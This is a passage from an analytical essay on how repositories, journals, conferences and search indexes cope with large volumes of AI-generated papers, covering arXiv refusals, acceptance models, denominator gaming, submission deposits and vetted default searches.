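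PubMed mostly relies on the selection of journals for MEDLINE and PubMed Central. However, researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health also deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, and PubMed lists these even if it doesn't otherwise cover the journal. The grant partly screens these papers because it is fairly good evidence that the researchers exist and had money for the study, though it is much weaker evidence that the result is right.

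### Where refused papers go

A paper that arXiv refuses can still appear in Google Scholar, which also indexes personal websites and ResearchGate. When Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't open an arXiv account, they used less restrictive sites to get their invented researcher into Google Scholar.

Limits on submissions can also send good papers to other repositories. After arXiv's October 2025 rule, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to post their surveys and position papers there, with a DOI. Those papers should remain easy to find by title, but they won't appear in arXiv's daily announcements.

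Nobody knows how many refused papers reappear elsewhere. Early in 2026, SocArXiv accepted new papers 37% faster than its 2025 average, but it takes only social science, so few of them probably came from arXiv. engrXiv's surge began before most of arXiv's new rules. The 1,655 misdated Zenodo records appeared a couple of months after the endorsement rule, but nobody has shown that their uploaders tried arXiv. A general increase in submissions would explain all three cases at least as well as refused papers moving from arXiv.

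arXiv could measure displacement fairly easily. It has the titles of the papers it rejects, and Zhao and colleagues, whose team includes arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, have already studied the references in some of them. Someone could search Google Scholar for a sample of those titles six months later. If 80% turned up, the gate would mainly be protecting arXiv's moderators and its announcements. If 20% did, it would be protecting Google Scholar's users as well.

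### What acceptance by a journal shows

If repositories can't keep weak papers out of broad indexes, a search engine could give more weight to acceptance by a journal or conference. Acceptance is still somewhat informative, since editors at *Organization Science* were much less likely to invite revisions of heavily generated submissions. But this evidence comes from one selective journal, and its editors' decisions are only a rough measure of quality.

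Bichler and Gopal use a mathematical model to ask when a journal encourages better research than a platform that only checks papers for errors. Each author divides effort between substance, *x*, which determines what the paper establishes, and presentation, *y*. The journal accepts the paper with probability

*e*(*π*<sub>0</sub> + *s*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *s*<sub>y</sub>*y*).

Here *e* is the intensity of expert assessment and *π*<sub>0</sub> sets a base level. The other two constants measure how strongly reviewers respond to substance and to polish. The platform has no expert assessment, so its *e* is zero.

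The journal leads to more substantive work only if reviewers reward polish, relative to substance, below a certain threshold. That threshold falls when polishing takes less time or money. Authors then put more into polishing, including some time or money that could have gone into another experiment. A slight preference for well-written papers among reviewers might have done no harm in 2019, but the same preference could do harm now. There is some evidence that reviewers have this preference. In an experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite, economists rated working papers higher after professional language editing, though editing may also have made the contributions easier to see.

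In the same model, weak papers reduce the value of acceptance. If *V* is the career value of a fully credible acceptance and *γ* is the share of accepted papers that make a genuine contribution, acceptance is worth *γV*. With 90 genuine papers and 10 weak ones, acceptance is worth 0.9*V*. If the number of weak papers rises to 60, the value falls to 0.6*V*. If a third of the genuine authors then leave, it falls to 0.5*V*.

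A journal's best response depends on what kind of weak papers it receives. If 400 submissions are correct but trivial and 100 are flawed, better sorting by significance is worth about four times as much as better error checking, before adjusting for papers that a stricter check would deter and for mistakes in what the journal accepts. Trivial papers may well become the larger group. In a 12-week experiment that Bichler and Gopal describe, 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour but lower for novelty and significance.

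These results follow from the assumptions, and a proof checker has verified some of the algebra, but this doesn't show that the assumptions fit real journals. Bichler and Gopal assume that AI makes it easier to carry out and present research but not to choose a good question or interpret the answer, which may not stay true for long. They use review data from the ICLR conference only to describe how reviewers behave, not to test whether easy generation has reduced substantive work or made any journal's reputation collapse.

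### Fixed acceptance rates

Conferences that accept a steady share of submissions have a more specific weakness. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, argue that somebody could flood a conference with bad papers to help other papers get in. If a conference receives *N*<sub>h</sub> human submissions and *N*<sub>a</sub> generated ones, accepts a fixed share *α* of the total, and rejects all the generated ones, the acceptance rate for human papers is

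*α*(1 + *N*<sub>a</sub>/*N*<sub>h</sub>).

The table applies this to a conference with 10,000 human submissions, a 25% acceptance rate and three reviews per paper.

| Generated submissions | Papers accepted | Human acceptance rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 25% | 30,000 |
| 2,500 | 3,125 | 31.3% | 37,500 |
| 5,000 | 3,750 | 37.5% | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 60,000 |

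In this example, the conference lowers its standard even though reviewers catch every generated paper. The same thing happens if the extra papers are bad ones that people wrote, whether or not anyone intended it.

Acceptance rates at some leading conferences have been steady. NeurIPS received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and more than 30,000 in 2025, yet its acceptance rate from 2021 to 2025 averaged 25.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard deviation at AAAI, another large AI conference, was 3.2 points, so organisers can let the rate vary. A stable rate doesn't prove that standards have fallen, because if good and bad submissions grow at the same pace, accepting the same share keeps the standard unchanged.

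Shan and colleagues tested the method with a single paper, which their software wrote and submitted, and then removed it. They don't report any use of the method beyond this test. They cite a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper and estimate that submitting it costs less than a dollar, so 5,000 papers would cost about $16,700. An author with ten average papers among the human-written submissions could expect 1.25 extra acceptances, at over $13,000 each, because most of the benefit goes to other authors. A paper mill with 500 average papers could expect about 62, at around $270 each. The attack therefore makes more financial sense for a large seller of authorship than for a single researcher.

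A conference's name shows that a paper did better than most of that year's submissions, but the standard can vary from year to year. If submissions double and the acceptance rate doesn't change, a search engine could give the name less weight until there is other evidence of quality, such as independent ratings of a sample of accepted papers. Any reduction should be cautious, because a fast-growing field may be attracting more good researchers.

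### Fees, deposits and identity checks

Bichler and Gopal place the journal-policy model of Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) among recent work on using capacity, fees and quotas to handle large numbers of papers. These measures burden different people. Adding capacity takes money from the repository or time from its volunteers, a quota delays prolific authors, and a fee is hardest on authors with little money.

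If a listed paper is worth $500 to somebody, generating it costs $15 and the repository accepts 80% of such papers, the expected gain from submitting one is 0.8 × $500 − $15 = $385. A submission fee would have to exceed $385 to deter these submissions, and few students could pay that much. Publication fees didn't stop paper mills from publishing thousands of articles in Hindawi journals, presumably because the mills passed the fees on to their customers. Those fees were due only on acceptance, however, so they gave the publisher a reason to accept papers and did nothing to discourage speculative submissions.

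A refundable deposit distinguishes better between honest and dishonest authors. Suppose authors deposit $200 and lose it if moderators confirm a fabrication. If moderators catch half of fabricated papers and wrongly penalise 1% of honest ones, a fabricator expects to lose $100 and an honest author $2. If they catch only 10% of fabricated papers, the fabricator expects to lose $20. The deposit therefore depends on good detection as much as a ban does. Some honest authors couldn't spare $200 even for a few weeks, so universities or funders would have to put up the deposit for them. Forfeited money should not go to the repository, because it could then earn more by rejecting more papers.

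Identity checks would help enforce a cap per person and would stop authors who don't exist, such as Elena Vasquez. Asking every co-author to confirm by email would also expose people who add famous names without permission. Sigurðsson describes several cases in which authors credited a paper to a collaboration without its clearance, and some of those authors had no connection to it. But a mill's customers would pass the checks, because they are real people who want their names on papers. The checks would also exclude authors who have good reason to hide their identity, perhaps because they criticise their own government's data.

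Avasthi proposes checking how the work was done instead. Authors would attach raw data, code and records of what their AI tools did, and moderators would process well-documented papers faster. One server for papers by AI agents already traces every reported number to an output file. Such checks would make invented experiments harder to pass off as real, but they wouldn't filter out formulaic survey analyses, which would have complete records. Theorists and historians have less to attach, and hospitals can't always share patients' data.

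### Storing everything and showing vetted work first

An index can also accept nearly everything and show only part of it by default. OpenAlex already hides poorly documented records this way, but it does not hide papers for poor science. Web of Science has come closer to sorting by quality with the journal *eLife*, which publishes its reviewers' assessments alongside papers. Since late 2024, Web of Science has included only *eLife* papers whose evidence the reviewers rated at least "solid".

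Suppose an index has 600 vetted papers on a topic, 5% of them weak, and 400 unvetted ones, 40% of them weak. If the default search covers only the vetted papers, 5% of the papers it searches are weak, compared with 19% for a search of everything. But the default also leaves out 240 of the 810 sound papers, or about 30%. The default might suit a nurse who needs a quick answer. Someone doing a systematic review would have to include the unvetted papers, and the interface should make that easy and show how many there are.

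New papers are the main difficulty because nearly all start out unvetted, so a reader who follows new work would see almost nothing by default. An index could include new papers based on other evidence, such as a successful reanalysis of deposited data or a formal proof that a checker has verified. It shouldn't rely on citations, because readers seldom cite papers they haven't seen.

Hiding a paper still harms an honest author who needs readers now. But the record stays in the index, and anyone who doubts the decision can look at the paper and ask for a review. If the index later changes its criteria, it can apply the new ones to every stored paper, which arXiv can't do with papers it never posted.
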